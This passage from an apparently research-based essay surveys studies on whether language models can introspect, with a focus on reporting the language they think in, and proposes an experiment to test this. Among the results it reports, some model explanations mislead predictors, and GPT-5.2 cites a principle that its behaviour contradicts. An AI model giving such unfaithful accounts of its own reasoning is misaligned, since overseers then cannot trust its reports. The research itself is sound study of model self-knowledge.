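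Blandfort and Pawar also estimated how much there was to know. If r is the correlation between a model's behaviour and the average behaviour of the others, and c is the highest correlation that noise in the measurements allows, the share of behaviour specific to the model is

1 − (r ÷ c)²

This came to about 0.04 for which school subjects are hard for a model, where the models largely agree, and up to about 0.97 for breaking rules while acting as an agent. The same reasoning applies to languages. A model with only general knowledge about AI models will answer "English", which is right for Llama 2 but wrong for Baichuan-2, which leans on Chinese. Only a comparison between such models can therefore separate general knowledge from self-knowledge.

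Models also give unreliable answers about which languages they know. Mukherjee, Meng and Anastasopoulos (2026), in *Lost in the Tower of Babel*, asked five models to list the languages they support, wording the request 20 different ways in English. Llama 4 Maverick listed between 1 and 183 languages depending on the wording, and English was the only one on every list. GPT-5.4 named 187 languages across all the wordings, but when the researchers had it write a sentence in each, a language detector confirmed only 134.

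Models also err in the other direction, denying abilities they appear to have. Claude Opus 4.6 answered "No" when asked whether it could write or speak Acehnese, a language of northern Sumatra, and then correctly translated an Acehnese sentence about a child's first day at school. Llama 4 Maverick said no to Welsh and then translated "Wyt ti'n byw yma?" as "Do you live here?" These cases are limited evidence, because a model that can read a language may be unable to write it. Better evidence comes from languages in which a model had already written a sentence that the detector recognised. When asked about those languages, Llama 4 Maverick said yes 64 per cent of the time, Qwen 3.5 70 per cent, Claude Opus 4.6 89 per cent and GPT-5.4 over 99 per cent. Writing one recognisable sentence is weak proof that a model can write a language, so some of the denials may be modest rather than false.

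Anthropic's graphs suggest one way such answers could arise. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, features for being unable to answer are active by default, and features for familiar names suppress them. In one case, Claude gave a wrong answer about a researcher's papers, apparently because the name was familiar. A model asked about Acehnese might likewise base its answer on how familiar the word "Acehnese" is. That would be a shallow kind of self-knowledge, and it would not help the model answer a question about its middle layers.

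### Signs of some access

Despite these results, models may still have some access to their internal states. Anthropic's study of introspective awareness tested this by planting a state and checking whether the model reported it. To make a state for "all caps", for example, the researchers took Claude's hidden states on a text in capital letters and subtracted those on a control text. They told Claude that someone might inject thoughts into its processing, added the resulting vector to its hidden states and asked whether it noticed anything. In one case, Claude Opus 4.1 replied that it noticed what seemed to be an injected thought related to loudness or shouting.

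Claude reported an injected thought before it had written anything that could have revealed the concept, so the detection must have happened inside the model. With the best injection strength and the best layer, about two thirds of the way through the model, Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 succeeded about 20 per cent of the time. In 100 trials without an injection, none of the publicly released models reported one. Injecting "shouting" could make a model say "shouting", but it is less obvious why it should make the model answer a yes-or-no question by saying that it has noticed something unusual. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* does not show directly that Claude represents its own states as such, and it treats other details of the replies, such as a remark that the thought felt too intense, as possible inventions.

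In another experiment from the study, the researchers put an out-of-place word, "bread", into Claude's reply as if Claude had written it. In its next turn, Claude called the word an accident. But when they also added a vector for "bread" to the hidden states from before that reply, Claude accepted the word as intended. So what Claude said about its reply depended on hidden states from before the reply. A model asked which language it had just used to translate "fleur" would also have to draw on its earlier hidden states.

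This does not show that a model could tell which language it thinks in. The injected concepts were sudden and out of place, while a model like Llama 2 leans towards English whenever it reads a French or Chinese word. A model might be able to report something sudden but not a tendency that hardly changes. The injected concepts were also topics, like loudness or bread, while a latent language is more like the form in which the model holds a topic. Swapping "Spanish" for "French" inside Claude did change which language it named, but it was naming the language of a passage it had read.

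Training can greatly improve models' reports about internals. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, used interpretability methods to find the right answers, then trained models to give them. In one task, they ran Qwen3-8B on a sentence such as "Paris is the capital of" and replaced a hidden state with one from the same sentence about Rome. The model being trained had to say whether the output would change and to what. In another task, it had to say whether removing a hint from a multiple-choice question would change the answer.

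| Model explaining Qwen3-8B | Replaced hidden state, exactly right (%) | Removed hint, exactly right (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, after training | 64.0 | 83.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, after training | 54.1 | 58.1 |
| Qwen3-8B, without training | 5.0 | 8.9 |

The bottom row describes the situation of ordinary users, who question models that have had no such training. The gap between the top two rows is evidence that a model has an advantage in explaining itself, but the advantage may come from similarity between the explaining model and the one it explains. On a third task, describing what features of Llama-3.1-8B respond to, the model itself scored 76.2 out of 100, its close relative Llama-3-8B scored 77.0, and Qwen3-8B scored 70.3. Llama-3.1-70B did worse than Qwen until the researchers aligned its hidden states with those of Llama-3.1-8B. This fits the view in *Can LLMs Introspect?* that the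 advantage comes from architecture. Li and colleagues also trained a copy of the model to give the explanations and left the original unchanged, so the two are not strictly the same model.

One could train a model in this way to report its latent language, but the training needs correct answers, and different probes give different answers. Labels from the plain logit lens would mostly teach Llama 2 to say "English" when it reads French, while labels from the geometric probe used by Bayazit and colleagues would more often teach it to say "French". Either way, the model would learn to reproduce the probe's results. The training could also change the latent language itself. Blandfort and Pawar found that training a model on records of its own behaviour changed that behaviour, so the model partly described how it had behaved before the training.

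Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, report evidence of self-knowledge in models without special training. They gave 18 models questions such as whether a patient with certain symptoms has heart disease, and asked for an answer and an explanation. A second model then had to predict the first model's answer for a slightly different patient, once without the explanation and once with it. They measured how much of the possible improvement the explanation delivered:

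gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

If the predictor is right 80 per cent of the time without the explanation and 86 per cent with it, the gain is 0.06 ÷ 0.20, or 30 per cent. Over 7,000 pairs of questions, the gains ranged from 11 to 37 per cent.

Any sensible explanation might help a predictor, so the study also tested explanations by models from other families that had given the same answer. The models' own explanations did better in all five families, by between 1.7 points (Gemma 3) and 4.3 points (GPT-5). For Claude 4.5, the gain was 30.2 per cent with its own explanations and 28.0 per cent with those of other models. So any good model's explanation could have provided roughly nine tenths of the benefit, and only the rest looks like self-knowledge. Between 5 and 15 per cent of explanations misled every predictor. GPT-5.2, for example, let a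 car kill four men instead of swerving into four women, saying it would not take active measures, but when the men and women changed places, it swerved into the men.

This small advantage is compatible with the failure that Blandfort and Pawar found. Their study asked models to predict their own behavior in general, while Mayne and colleagues asked for an explanation together with an actual answer, when the model could draw on the states that produced that answer. If this explains the difference, it is better to ask a model which language it just used than which language it generally uses.

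### Naming a language and using it

Even a model that names its language correctly may not be getting the name from whatever controls its behaviour. *What Attention Recalls and Recurrence Controls in Hybrid Language Models* (Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues, 2026) studies models that carry information from earlier text in two ways. Attention can look up individual earlier tokens, as in Llama, while a *recurrent state* is a fixed-size summary that the model updates as it reads. The researchers had a model read an instruction such as "Answer only in French", erased one of these two stores of information, and then asked a question in English.

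With only the attention store, the model answered a greeting with "Hello!" but said "French" when asked for its answer language. With only the recurrent state, it answered "Bonjour!" and named its language as "Français". Across 18 languages, Qwen3.5-4B followed the instruction about which language to answer in 97 per cent of the time with both stores, 70 per cent with the recurrent state alone and 1 per cent with attention alone. In the naming test, Qwen3.5-9B with attention alone gave the language's English name 90 per cent of the time and its native name 5 per cent. With the recurrent state alone, it gave the English name 10 per cent of the time and the native name 95 per cent.

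Erasing a store puts a model in an unnatural condition, so the researchers also combined the attention store from one text with the recurrent state from another. Each text contained a small dictionary and an instruction to answer in a different language. In at least 99 per cent of cases, Qwen3.5-4B and Falcon-H1-3B looked up the word from the first text and answered in the language specified in the second.

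The split was less clear in other models. Falcon-H1-3B did poorly on the naming test, and the 34-billion-parameter Falcon-H1 didn't fit the pattern, since with the recurrent state alone it usually gave the language's name in English. The experiment also concerns the language of the reply, which the instruction had named, so a model could look it up. It still bears on whether a model can tell which language it thinks in, because a correct report and the behaviour it describes can depend on separate stores of information. A model could similarly say it thinks in English because it has read that models do, while its middle layers lean towards English for unrelated reasons.

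### How to test the answer

In these studies, no one asks a model which language it thinks in and compares the answer with the model's hidden states. Researchers could run this test on open models, and most of its parts already exist.

A test of whether models can tell which language they think in would need models that ought to give different answers. Llama 2, Baichuan-2 and LLM-jp are a reasonable start, because Llama 2's middle layers lean towards English, Baichuan-2's towards Chinese and LLM-jp's mostly towards Japanese. Researchers would have to question the chat version of each model and measure the latent language of that same version on the same prompts. They should score the answers separately against the lens and the geometric probe.

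Each trial would begin with a short task, such as translating "fleur" into Chinese, so that the model has earlier states to draw on. The next message would ask which language the model had used to work out the answer and list the same options in varying order, including "none" and "I cannot tell". The question would appear in English, French, Chinese and Japanese, and in many wordings, because wording made so much difference to Mukherjee and colleagues' results. The model would have to answer without written reasoning, because it could identify the language from that text.

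A correct answer would prove little by itself. LLM-jp may well say "Japanese" because it knows that it is a Japanese model. The baseline should therefore be another model's guess, given the same conversation and the first model's name, developer and training mix:

advantage = share of trials in which the model names its own latent language − share in which other models name it correctly

If LLM-jp were right in 70 per cent of trials and the other models in 75 per cent, there would be no sign of introspection. Ideally, one of the other models would be a near copy of LLM-jp, such as the same design trained from a different random start, because similarity between models explained most of what looked like self-knowledge in earlier studies.

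The researchers should also change the latent language while keeping the text the same. Adding one list of numbers to Swallow's middle layers turned their English readouts into Japanese ones, so they could add it during the task and see whether the answer changes too. The four sources of an answer predict different results:

| Source of the answer | Same question in another language | Model with another latent language | Latent language changed, text unchanged |
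|---|---|---|---|
| Training text | May change, if writers in that language tell another story | Changes only if the training text did | No change |
| Assistant character | Little change | Changes with the developer | No change |
| Inference from the conversation | Changes to the language of the question | Little change | No change |
| Introspection | Changes only if the latent language does | Changes to match | Changes to match |

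A positive result in the last column would still need a control, because the added numbers might push the model towards the word "Japanese". The researchers could ask in the same trial which language the prompt was in. If that answer also changed to "Japanese", the result would show this push rather than a report of the language the model thinks in. They would also need evidence that the added numbers change how the model works and not only the lens's output.

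Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, offer a further check that doesn't rely on the content of the answer. They trained Qwen3 models to choose between options, such as washing machines that differ in noise and price, for invented characters with hidden preferences. They then asked the models to state those preferences, a task they had not been trained on. Early in training, the choices of a 32-billion-parameter model already matched the hidden preferences well (a correlation of 0.82), but its stated preferences matched its choices poorly (0.25). Later in training, these correlations were 0.92 and 0.83.

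They built 32 pairs of models from these two stages and worked out which parts of each model mattered for choosing and which for reporting. The two sets of parts had an average similarity of 0.34 in models that reported accurately and 0.08 in those that didn't, so reports seem to be accurate when they draw on the same stored preferences as the choices. The same method could be applied to languages by comparing the parts that make the middle layers lean towards English with the parts that produce the answer "English". If the two sets overlapped little, the answer would probably not be based on that lean, even if it was correct.

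A model's size may affect whether it passes the test. In the main experiment by Atkinson and colleagues, only the largest Qwen3 model learned to report its new preferences, while those with 4 and 8 billion parameters tended to report roughly the opposite of what they did. Concept injection also worked best in the most capable Claude models. The models whose latent languages researchers have compared most closely have between 7 and 13 billion parameters, so if they failed, larger models might still pass.
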